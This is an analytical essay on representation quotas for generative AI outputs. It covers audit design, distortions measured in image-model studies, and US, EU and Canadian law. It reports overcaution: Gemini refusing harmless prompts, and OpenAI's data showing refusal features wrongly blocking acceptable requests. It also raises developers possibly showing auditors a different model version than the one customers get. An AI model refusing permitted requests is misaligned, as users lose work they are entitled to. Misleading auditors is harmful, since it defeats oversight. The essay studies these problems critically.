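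The proposed audit fixes the model, prompt, range of settings, target and tolerance in advance. The developer submits records of how it generated the pictures, including the random seeds (the numbers that determine each picture's starting noise). The auditor then estimates the largest gap from the target at any of the chosen settings. The model passes if the whole margin of error is within the tolerance and fails if the whole margin is outside it. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

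Rahman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image model, with and without a correction called StayFair. A classifier scored each picture from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). The target average was 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.10.

| Prompt | Largest gap, standard model | Largest gap with StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37–0.47 | 0.16–0.26 | Fail |
| Librarian | 0.41–0.51 | 0.34–0.44 | Fail |
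| Scientist | 0.07–0.17 | 0.04–0.14 | Inconclusive |

StayFair brought the pictures of lawyers much closer to the target and made less difference for librarians, but both prompts still failed. An audit that reported only whether the model had improved would not have shown those failures.

The researchers trained a second, smaller model to predict the scores without generating every picture, which cut the time per sample from 5 seconds to 0.26. At some settings, its predictions could be off by about 0.09 on average, and the ranges in the table don't include this error. It makes little difference to the clear failures but could change the verdict for the scientist.

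The shortcut also barely reduces the number of pictures needed for a single audit. For each prompt, the researchers generated 7,600 real pictures to train and check the smaller model, while testing eight settings directly with 1,000 pictures each would take 8,000. Auditors would save more by reusing the smaller model, but they might have to retrain it when the image generator is updated.

The right settings to test depend on how people use the model. If a company runs the model and fixes the guidance scale, the auditor should use the setting that customers get. If anyone can download the model and change the scale, a test at one setting provides little evidence about the others.

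Hidden instructions and personalisation could create similar differences. A company might tell the model to vary the people it shows, then remove that instruction in a later update. Results might also differ between a new account and one whose history the system uses. An auditor who tested only the bare model, or only new accounts, would miss these effects.

An audit report should therefore record the date, model version, settings, language, location and type of account. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a hiring tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports lacked version numbers. Some new reports had also replaced the old ones at the same web address. The researchers recommend that regulators keep every audit in a public archive and require version numbers.

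For a generative model, the regulator could also require developers to keep a copy of each version and its hidden instructions. An auditor could then rerun a sample of recorded requests with the same settings and random seeds. If the pictures differed substantially from those in the records, the developer would have to explain why. Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts would still be necessary, because the developer could give customers a different version from the one it stored.

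## What would a representation requirement distort?

A developer that complies honestly with a representation requirement has to change what its model produces. The change can make pictures of the past inaccurate, override what a user asked for, or add people who all look alike. The distortion depends largely on how the developer moves the outputs towards the target.

### How developers move outputs towards a target

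Developers can rewrite the prompt, edit the numbers the model computes from the prompt, or train the model further. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares several such methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 3, with 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations. The table shows results when the only goal was gender balance. The shares follow from the paper's fairness score. The other two columns are automatic ratings; higher is better.

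| Method | Average share of the rarer gender | Match to the prompt | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Adding a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 15% | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| Naming a gender in each prompt | 37% | 0.766 | 0.586 |
| Editing the prompt's numbers (FairImagen) | 28% | 0.771 | 0.541 |

A general request for fairness did little to equalize gender shares. Naming a gender in each prompt came closest to equal shares, but this method adds a gender even to prompts that already imply one.

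The FairImagen method finds the directions in which the numbers that represent prompts about men and women differ, and removes most of that difference. This step alone can produce people of indistinct gender, such as a man who appears feminine, so the method adds some random variation back. Correcting gender and race together also made the pictures' backgrounds and styles less consistent, so a user could get a different kind of picture as well as different people.

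Further training changes the model itself, so only someone with its weights can do it. Jung and colleagues warn that a model trained to balance gender and then race may lose its progress on gender. To prevent this, they kept using earlier pictures and tests throughout training. Afterwards, the model's pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, scoring 0.30 instead of 0.31.

Correcting one attribute can unbalance others, whichever method a developer uses. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) corrected eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity and clothing, for 26 occupations. In more than 29 percent of cases, another attribute became less balanced. In one test, pictures of South Asian athletes showed mostly men, so adding ethnic variety to pictures of athletes reduced the share of women. The study used Stable Diffusion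 1.4, and the rate may differ in newer models.

The side effects can also be mixed. *DebiasPI* (2025) reports that asking a model to balance race improved its gender balance but made skin tones less diverse. A developer can limit the damage by measuring how correcting each attribute affects the others, then ordering the corrections accordingly. Shukla and colleagues did this and got an average imbalance score of 0.33, against 0.52 for an earlier method.

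Pictures of several people raise a further problem, because many methods push everyone in the picture the same way. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* tested one of these methods, Embedding Arithmetic, on FLUX.1-Dev images of two to four people. About 81 percent of the faces belonged to one racial category without correction, while Embedding Arithmetic brought every category within 6 percentage points of an equal share.

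However, the people within each picture became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the mix of race and gender within a picture fell from 0.52 to 0.29.

The paper's alternative, which steers each person separately, raised the score to 0.79. But racial balance across pictures was less even, with at least one category 22 points from an equal share, and a three-person picture took 14.6 seconds to generate instead of 7.8.

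### Google's Gemini images in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated pictures of people, built on the Imagen 2 model. Within weeks, users were sharing historically false results. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

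The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google's users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned the feature to show that range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

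Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. He wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. His account does not explain how Google tuned Gemini, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the errors came from rewritten prompts, further training or something else.

No law had set Google a quota, so the episode is evidence about steering rather than regulation. It still matters for how a rule is written, because Google's system failed to recognise the historical scenes and explicit requests that Google meant to exempt. A legal exemption would face the same difficulty unless developers built systems that could recognise the exempt cases.

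### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

A few months later, Wan, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles measured this kind of error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They built a test of 756 entries, each naming a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. They used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to label each entry with the races or genders present. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

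The researchers asked two image models, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, to show the faces of representative people from each group. They then repeated the request, adding either an instruction to show people from diverse groups or a statement that anyone could have the role regardless of gender, skin colour or race. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories.

The table gives DALL·E 3's results on race. The middle column shows how many of the seven categories the picture got right, either by including a group that was present or by leaving out one that was absent. The last column converts the paper's measure of excess diversity into a number of groups.

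| Instruction | Categories correct | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 1.3 |
| Diverse groups | 57% | 2.0 |
| Diverse groups, with facts from Wikipedia | 69% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can have the role | 56% | 2.2 |
| Anyone can have the role, with facts from Wikipedia | 69% | 1.0 |

The instructions made about half a category more wrong in the average picture. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

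Wan and colleagues report a more dramatic 182 percent increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, averaged across DALL·E 3's results for race and gender. For race alone, the increase was about 57 percent. The gender figures are less reliable because one row is identical for both models on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

DALL·E 3 was also often wrong without any instruction, but some of those errors probably came from the classifier, which may have sorted people of one race into several categories.

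The rows with Wikipedia facts show a possible remedy. A language model added information from Wikipedia passages about who took part in the event to DALL·E 3's prompt. The resulting pictures were more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction. The comparison is biased towards this method because the researchers used the same kind of Wikipedia search to establish the correct answers. Telling the language model to think step by step was less reliable. Its output could state that only men had taken part and still include plans for changing that.

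Fu and colleagues later found that the results also depend on the steering method. When they tried prompts such as "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", naming a gender in each prompt added women to the pictures, while FairImagen still produced mostly men.

Supporters of a requirement can fairly reply that a rule could apply only to underspecified prompts. It could require a mix of races among doctors without requiring one among the signatories of an eighteenth-century document. An audit based on a published list of everyday prompts would exclude historical ones.

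The reply establishes what the rule requires, but a developer may comply by applying a correction to every prompt, including historical ones. To prevent this, a regulator could also test historical prompts and fail any model whose correction makes those outputs inaccurate, even if it meets its target.

In March 2025, OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its 4o image generator. It checked whether the generator showed the expected people for prompts that imply a uniform group without naming its attributes, such as "the founding fathers". The generator did so 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for DALL·E 3. By OpenAI's measures, it also showed a wider range of people for open prompts. Accuracy and variety can improve together, though the newer model was also more capable in general.

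The test leaves out prompts in which the user states the attributes, because OpenAI expects the model to follow those even when the result is historically inaccurate. It also leaves out events with a mix of participants, where a model can go wrong by showing too few groups or the wrong proportions. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or separate scores for race and gender. Another of the test's examples is "a stereotypical Indian person", and a model can get full marks for a demeaning picture as long as the person looks Indian.

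### Variety within groups

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) separates two failures that a representation requirement might address: erasure, where a group hardly appears, and stereotyping, where it appears only in a few fixed roles or forms. A count detects erasure but misses stereotyping, because it records only that someone from the group is present.

If a rule required disabled people in a certain share of pictures, a set in which all the disabled people used wheelchairs could fully meet it. When Jung and colleagues asked three image models for people with a disability, all three showed too many wheelchair users and too few people with other disabilities, such as impaired sight or hearing, compared with US health statistics.

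Such a rule might even make the pattern worse. Auditors can count only what they can see, and a wheelchair is much easier to recognise than deafness. Similarly, if raters often disagree about who looks Hispanic, a developer that wants its images to count reliably towards the requirement has a reason to have its model show people with the most obvious ethnic markers, including stereotyped clothing or settings.

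Generated faces already vary less in some groups than in others. Mucher and colleagues audited three image models using software that turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. They measured how much more the pictures in a group resembled one another than they resembled pictures of other groups. Pictures classified as Black were the most alike in all three models. In Flux Schnell, whose faces were the most varied overall, this difference was 0.110 for Black faces, on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1.

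Skin tone showed a similar pattern. In Google's Imagen 4 Fast, the darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next band of skin tones. Only 40 pictures fell in the darkest band, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Some of the similarity may also come from real features that people in one racial group share, or from the software being worse at telling Black faces apart. But the finding held for three models from different companies, so a developer that generated more Black faces might mostly add near-copies.

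Besides counting the pictures of each group, an auditor could measure how alike they are and require, for example, that pictures of one group vary about as much as pictures of another. But there is no agreed scale for how different two faces should be.

Language models portray social groups in stereotyped and uniform ways. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4's stories about Chinese people included kung fu, and its stories about Latina women relied on words such as "passionate" and "vibrant". In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models spoke as members of different groups. Their answers as Middle Eastern and Hispanic people varied less than their answers as members of other ethnic groups, and used more words that distinguish the group from others.

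*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces this to training. A model learns to give the most probable wording, which favours the typical answer over the range of answers people give. Most online text also doesn't state who wrote it. When a text mentions a group by name, the writer may well be an outsider, so the model learns what others say about the group.

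To test the second point, they compared answers from four 2023 models with answers from 3,200 people. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. When the models played a person with impaired vision and described what that is like, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-4's answer about immigration in that role focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

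Newer models have a related weakness. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predict the survey answers of Americans with one, two or three given traits. Among real respondents, the effects of two traits roughly add up. Black Republicans, for example, differ from the average American by about the sum of how Black Americans and Republicans each differ.

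The models mostly answered as if the person had only one of the traits. The test identified the errors a model made when given each trait alone, then checked which of them reappeared when it was given both. A single trait explained the result better than the combination in 75 to 82 percent of cases. In the calibration for GPT-4o-mini, a model that combined traits perfectly would score about 40 percent on this measure, and one that always ignored a trait would score about 84 percent.

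The models most consistently dropped race and religion, the strongest influences on real opinions. Telling a model to combine both traits did not help. The study covers multiple-choice questions from US surveys between 2017 and 2021, so results for open-ended writing could differ. But a chatbot could apparently meet a quota for the views of Black Republicans by repeating those of Republicans in general.

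### Ignored requests and refusals

A correction can override users' explicit requests. The system that steers each person separately would answer a request for "four male doctors" with a mixed group, as its developers acknowledge. They suggest adding software that reads the prompt first and turns off the correction wherever the user has specified an attribute.

An auditor could easily test for this distortion by sending 1,000 explicit requests, half for people the model usually draws and half for people it rarely draws, and counting how many pictures match the request. The test would also catch an uncorrected model that keeps drawing men when a user asks for a female mechanic.

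A developer could also meet a target by refusing to draw people, so a rule would need a limit on wrong refusals, like the one China sets. The extreme case was Google's pause on generating images of people, which prevented Wan and colleagues from including Gemini in their study. A developer facing a legal penalty would more likely release a model that declines whenever a prompt touches on race or history.

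Caution can lead a system to refuse permitted requests, as OpenAI's figures for its 4o generator show. On prompts that outside testers had written to probe the generator's limits, letting the chatbot refuse requests cut the rate of prohibited results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent, but raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly refused from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. On prompts meant to reflect real use, the share wrongly refused was only 0.7 percent. These tests concerned matters such as violence and sexual content, but a developer facing fines over proportions would have a similar choice.

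### False balance on viewpoints

Like neutrality under the American rule, equal space for viewpoints can conflict with accuracy. Suppose one party says that crime rose last year, another says that it fell, and reliable figures show a fall of 10 percent. An answer that gives each party 100 words makes a settled question look open. Equal space makes more sense for the question of whether to hire more police, where the parties may agree on the figures and still want different things.

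Many political questions mix policy and fact, so a rule would have to separate them. It could reserve equal space for each party's policy and let the model state established facts without counting them toward any party's share. Somebody would still have to decide which facts are established, and the parties may dispute that too.

Equal shares can also misstate how much support a view has. With five parties, one with 2 percent of the vote gets the same fifth of the answer as one with 40 percent. Weighting by votes or seats, as France does for speaking time, avoids this but gives new parties very little space. If a party has no position on the question, the model has to invent one, pad the answer or break the rule.

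A regulator could look for false balance by asking a model several hundred factual questions with well-documented answers before and after the developer applied the rule. A drop in correct answers, or a rise in answers that present the question as undecided, would measure the distortion.

### Groups outside the official categories

A rule can lead a model to exclude groups the rule does not name. If four racial categories must each make up a quarter of the people shown, a model that showed Native Americans in 1 percent of its pictures would move closer to the target by dropping them.

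Steering systems can build in the same omission. The one that treats each person separately randomly assigns them to one of eight groups, which combine two genders with four races (white, Black, Asian and Indian). By default, it never assigns anyone to be Latino, Middle Eastern or Native American. Its developers chose the short list because classifiers handle those categories more reliably, and users can change the assignments. But if a law set quotas, developers would probably build the law's list of groups into the software.

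A rule that set low minimum shares instead of exact ones would leave room for other groups. It could also require that the correction not lower any group's share, although small shares are hard to measure.

### The distortion already present

These costs should be compared with the output of unregulated models, which is far from neutral. In the test by Fu and colleagues, the uncorrected model showed the rarer gender in only 8 percent of pictures for the average occupation. DALL·E 3 got about 35 percent of the racial categories wrong in historical pictures without diversity instructions, and adding the instructions raised that by about 8 percentage points. Even without a quota, models made members of the same group look alike, used wheelchairs as the default way to show disability, and portrayed minorities one-sidedly.

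A simple comparison of percentages doesn't show whether a distortion is visible in a single picture. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier is usually wrong on its own, and most users can see that. A picture of a male doctor is accurate, and the distortion appears only across many pictures, which few users compare. People who care most about the truth of each picture will therefore weigh the two kinds of distortion differently from people who care about the overall impression.

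How often users make each kind of request also matters. If they request ordinary doctors and teachers far more often than historical scenes, a correction that improves the first and slightly harms the second will improve many more pictures than it harms.

The loss of accuracy looks like the most avoidable distortion, since adding facts to the prompt more than reversed it in one experiment and OpenAI's newer generator improved on both accuracy and variety. Testing how models handle explicit requests and when they refuse could limit two of the others. Stereotyping is harder to prevent, because a model can meet any numerical target while always showing each group in the same way. A quota would probably help most where a group is almost absent, as Black people were in Imagen's pictures, and much less where the group already appears often but always in the same role.

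## Would such a rule be lawful, and against whom could it be enforced?

Whether such a rule would be lawful depends on the country. In the United States, a law that set representation quotas for an AI model's outputs would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The EU and Canada have more room for cultural rules, within limits set by their own constitutional law and trade agreements. In any country, a regulator could enforce the rule most easily against a company that runs its own model and earns money there, and hardly at all against someone who uses a downloaded model at home.

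### Why broadcasters were easier to regulate

Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments decide who may broadcast and on what conditions. A station that ignores those conditions can lose its licence.

In the United States, the scarcity of frequencies also gave the government a constitutional justification. In 1964 a Pennsylvania station owned by Red Lion Broadcasting aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the federal regulator ordered it to give him time to reply. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1969. It reasoned that only a few people could have a frequency, so the government could require them to air other people's views.

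The Court refused to extend this reasoning to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. Supporters of the law argued that a few owners controlled the press, much as people now argue that a few companies control the strongest AI models. The Court did not dispute the concentration, but it ruled that the government could not tell editors what to print.

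Unlike broadcasters, AI companies don't need a radio frequency to operate. Chips and electricity are expensive, but one company's chatbot does not stop another's from working. No US agency licenses AI models, and the closest equivalent to a broadcasting licence is probably China's registration process for public AI services.

Supporters of a representation requirement might prefer to compare AI with cable television. In 1997 the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a law that made cable companies carry local stations. But the Court treated that law as neutral because a local station qualified regardless of what it showed, whereas a rule that counts women or Canadian songs depends on what the output contains.

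### Does the First Amendment protect AI outputs?

The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis. But the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. The majority left open whether this reasoning covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

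A chatbot differs from a feed because no person wrote or chose the particular answer. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, an anonymous online guide, reports that a federal judge in Florida drew on this opinion in May 2025.

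The case before that judge, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge declined to decide at that early stage whether they were, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive the words. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the court will not decide the question in this case.

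Civil liberties groups had asked for a broader ruling. In a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of both its creators and its users. It warned that if this output were not protected, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the government.

A developer might have trouble claiming that every imbalance is its message. If an image model draws men in 97 percent of its portraits because of its training data, and the developer calls this a flaw, the imbalance looks like an accident. But a law requiring 50 percent women would still force the developer to deliberately show people in proportions the government chose. Users could also object if the rule changed what they received. A representation requirement would face serious First Amendment objections even if courts decided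 that some AI outputs are not the developer's speech.

### Are targets riskier than measurement?

Mucher and colleagues warn that demographic targets could amount to compelled speech and "racial balancing". They argue that audits like theirs are safer, because auditors report what a model produces without telling the company what it should produce.

Developers have a strong compelled-speech argument, given *Tornillo* and *Moody*. The government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Even if a court accepted that reducing stereotypes was a compelling interest, a developer could point to less intrusive ways to pursue it, such as paying for better training data.

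The argument about racial balancing is weaker. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling concerned university admissions, where giving a place to one applicant denied it to another. Mucher and colleagues themselves note that the constitutional ban concerns classifying people to distribute benefits or burdens. A lawyer depicted in an AI output is not a person and receives neither. A court might still object to any law that requires companies to count by race, but it would have to extend the 2023 ruling. A target for women would face a less demanding equal-protection test, and one for Canadian songs would not involve race. Both would still have to survive a free-speech challenge.

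To show that measurement is legally safer, the researchers contrast two court decisions. One went against a California requirement that companies assess whether their online content could harm children, and the other left in place a Texas requirement that platforms describe how they use algorithms to provide content. Courts are thus more willing to let laws make companies state facts than opinions.

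A count of faces by race falls between the two. The number of pictures is a fact, but each racial label is a judgment, and the raters in the audit often disagreed about who looked Hispanic. According to an article on AI transparency laws in Lawfare, a legal publication, disclosure laws are harder to defend when they require assessments of possible bias. The audit used occupations, places and surnames in its prompts, but this does not remove the difficulty, because software still sorts every face by race.

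A government could avoid much of the problem by running the tests and publishing the results itself, since the developer would not have to say anything. But if officials then penalised models that missed the census figures, the measurement would become a target that developers had to meet.

Courts are already considering how much disclosure about AI the law can require. A California law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law, but a federal judge denied its request on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed in July supporting transparency on the ground that developers control most of the information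 about how their systems work.

### Colorado's law and the Federal Trade Commission

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. It did not require AI outputs to represent groups in set proportions, but the dispute over it is a good guide to how the current federal government might treat a state that imposed such a requirement.

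In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its AI law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and its instructions to the model. The Justice Department joined the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

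A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI law on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law covers only technology used for important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

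The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has since criticised the replacement as well. On 1 July it issued a proposed policy statement, which President Trump had ordered in December 2025. The vote was 2–0, according to the FTC (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out its reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

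1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask.
2. Users therefore don't expect a company to pursue other aims through the answers.
3. A company that steers outputs towards an undisclosed aim may be deceiving them, which federal law prohibits.
4. A state law is no excuse, and federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

The proposal covers deliberate steering, so a model's ordinary factual errors would not count as deception. It names Colorado because the state's new law might make developers liable when their customers use AI in discriminatory ways, and the FTC fears that developers would respond by altering outputs.

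A representation requirement would put more direct pressure on developers to alter outputs, but whether an altered output would deceive anyone depends on the request. A user who asks for "a doctor" and gets a picture of a woman has received what they asked for. The FTC would have a better case if a user asked for an accurate historical scene and the developer had secretly changed who appeared in it.

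Disclosure could also solve the problem. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing its model's aims in a prominent and lasting notice. A line in the terms of service might not be enough. An image generator could display the message, "If you don't specify a gender, this tool shows women and men equally often." If a state required both the equal shares and the message, the FTC would have little to call deceptive. But Arnold & Porter note that the agency might still argue that such a law obstructs federal policy. They also note that it is unclear whether a general notice about obeying anti-discrimination law would suffice.

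### Objections to the FTC's proposal

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that a company cannot mislead reasonable consumers by complying with state law, because they expect companies to obey the law. EPIC adds that algorithmic discrimination may itself be an unfair practice under the law the FTC enforces. In an earlier case, the FTC found that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition had harmed customers, especially women and people of colour.

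EPIC's argument about expectations is more convincing for well-known civil rights laws than for a new quota. Few users would guess that a state had set the share of women in pictures of pilots, so they would need a notice.

Critics also object to the FTC's evidence. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments* (2026) point out that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect. Companies also make different promises. xAI advertised Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, likewise objects that the FTC drew one industry-wide promise from different companies' marketing. He argues that the agency needs outside evidence of how consumers understand an implied claim unless the claim is reasonably clear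 from the advertisement.

Both EPIC and the three groups deny that a policy statement can override state law. The three groups compare it with an internet policy statement that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2005 and later tried to enforce against the cable company Comcast. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order against Comcast because the commission had not tied the order to any duty Congress had given it.

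The three groups mainly object that the proposal would let a government agency judge which outputs are accurate enough. They say even a politically neutral agency could not have this power, because the Constitution leaves the balance of private expression to speakers and their audiences. If they are right, a representation requirement would be unconstitutional too. A group that wants the law to require more diverse outputs therefore cannot easily use this argument against the FTC without weakening its own position.

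As of 31 August 2026, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC interprets existing law, and the FTC would have to persuade a court to accept that interpretation in each case.

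### Cultural rules in the EU and Canada

European law allows cultural quotas more readily, but it restricts who can adopt them. The EU's treaties do not allow it to harmonise national laws for cultural reasons alone, so it adopted its television and streaming quotas as rules for a single market in services. It would need a similar justification for AI quotas, perhaps that conflicting national quotas made it hard to offer the same chatbot across Europe.

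A member state can pursue cultural aims more openly. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Spanish law that made broadcasters spend part of their revenue on European films, most of it on films in Spain's official languages. The court accepted protecting a language as a legitimate reason to restrict business.

However, many American technology companies run their European operations from Ireland. In 2023 the same court ruled that Austria could not impose general obligations on online platforms based in another member state. A French quota for chatbots could face the same objection. France might reply that the directive behind that ruling leaves room for measures that promote cultural and linguistic diversity, and a court would have to decide how much.

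Canada's constitution protects free expression but allows reasonable limits. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, but indicated that Quebec could require French to be more prominent than other languages. By that logic, a rule requiring a minimum share of French or Canadian recommendations would be easier to defend than one that excluded others.

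Canada's broadcasting law is a poor fit for chatbots, though. Parliament extended it to online streaming in 2023, but the law's definition of a programme excludes material that is mostly text. An AI service that streams generated songs to the public would come closer to meeting that definition than one that writes an essay for a single user. A general AI quota would probably need a new law.

Trade agreements add another limit. In the World Trade Organization's services agreement, negotiated in the 1990s, the EU made no commitment to open its audiovisual market, which left it free to keep its quotas. It did make commitments on computer services. A music generator might count as an audiovisual service and a general chatbot as a computer service, so the same quota could be lawful for the first and open to challenge for the second.

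Canada's 2020 trade agreement with the United States and Mexico exempts cultural industries such as film, music, publishing and broadcasting, but doesn't mention generative AI. It also lets the United States retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect, so Canada could adopt a lawful quota and still face tariffs on unrelated goods. The agreement restricts demands for source code but allows regulators to obtain code for a specific investigation, so it would not rule out a targeted audit.

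### Who is responsible for an output?

A single picture can be shaped by the developer that trains the model, another company that builds an app with its own hidden instructions, and the user who writes the prompt. Suppose a developer's model meets a target by showing women in half of its pictures of doctors. An app then adds "in the style of a 1950s advertisement" to every request, and the share falls to 20 percent. The app maker caused the shortfall, even though it didn't train the model.

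A regulator could find the cause by testing the model with and without the app's instructions. It could then hold each company responsible for what it controls, and leave out anything the user specified. The app maker might have a good defence if it sells the product as a tool for 1950s advertisements. The rule would therefore need an exemption for specialised products, or apply only to general-purpose ones.

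Colorado's new law divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the three groups, it allocates fault between companies in discrimination cases and limits the developer's liability to uses it intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory acts. Without such a provision, a large developer could use its contracts to pass the whole risk to small app makers.

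The EU's AI Act also assigns duties to different companies. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on the original developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This test would work badly for representation requirements, because a company can change who appears in the pictures with one sentence of instructions, which uses almost no computing power.

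### What can a regulator do about downloadable models?

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take back the copies. Users can change the settings, remove filters or train the model further, and the developer may never know. A regulator could still test the model as released, with the recommended settings. It could also require websites that host models to remove versions that fail, although copies would remain elsewhere.

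A correction that rewrites prompts may be lost when someone downloads only the weights. A correction made by further training is stored in the weights, so downloaders get it too, but a user with some skill can remove it by training the model again. A rule for downloadable models would therefore favour further training, which costs more and can make the model worse at other things.

The most practical approach is to regulate the businesses that offer these models to the public. A foreign developer that gives its model away may have no local business to fine, but a company that runs the downloaded model for a million customers has an office, revenue and records. Someone who makes pictures on a home computer has little effect on what others see, and checking that person's outputs would intrude on their privacy. The drawback is that a small company that adopts a free model would have to do the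 testing its developer avoided.

### Which penalties have worked?

France's radio quota changed what most stations play even though the sanctions were light. Stations had to keep dealing with the regulator that licensed them, whereas an AI company without a licence has less reason to worry about a warning.

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The fines under New York's hiring-software law may be too low to do that. Under the EU's AI Act, many of the maximum fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million.

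The threat of losing a market can make a provider comply quickly. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later with new privacy notices, a way to opt out of training and an age check. Officials could verify these changes by looking at the product, but they would need a new audit to verify a correction to the output distribution.

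Companies can also withdraw a service rather than comply. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A developer might likewise withdraw its image generator from a small country to avoid a quota. It would be less likely to leave the whole EU market, so a joint European rule would have more force than 27 national ones.

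Purchasing conditions are the safest legal option in the United States. The three groups accept that the order against "woke AI", which M-26-04 carries out, may well be lawful for models the government buys, because a government can choose what speech it adopts as its own. A school district could similarly prefer an image generator that shows a wide range of people, although explicit racial targets might lead to a lawsuit. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. A district could therefore set conditions for the version it buys but not for what the company offers everyone else.

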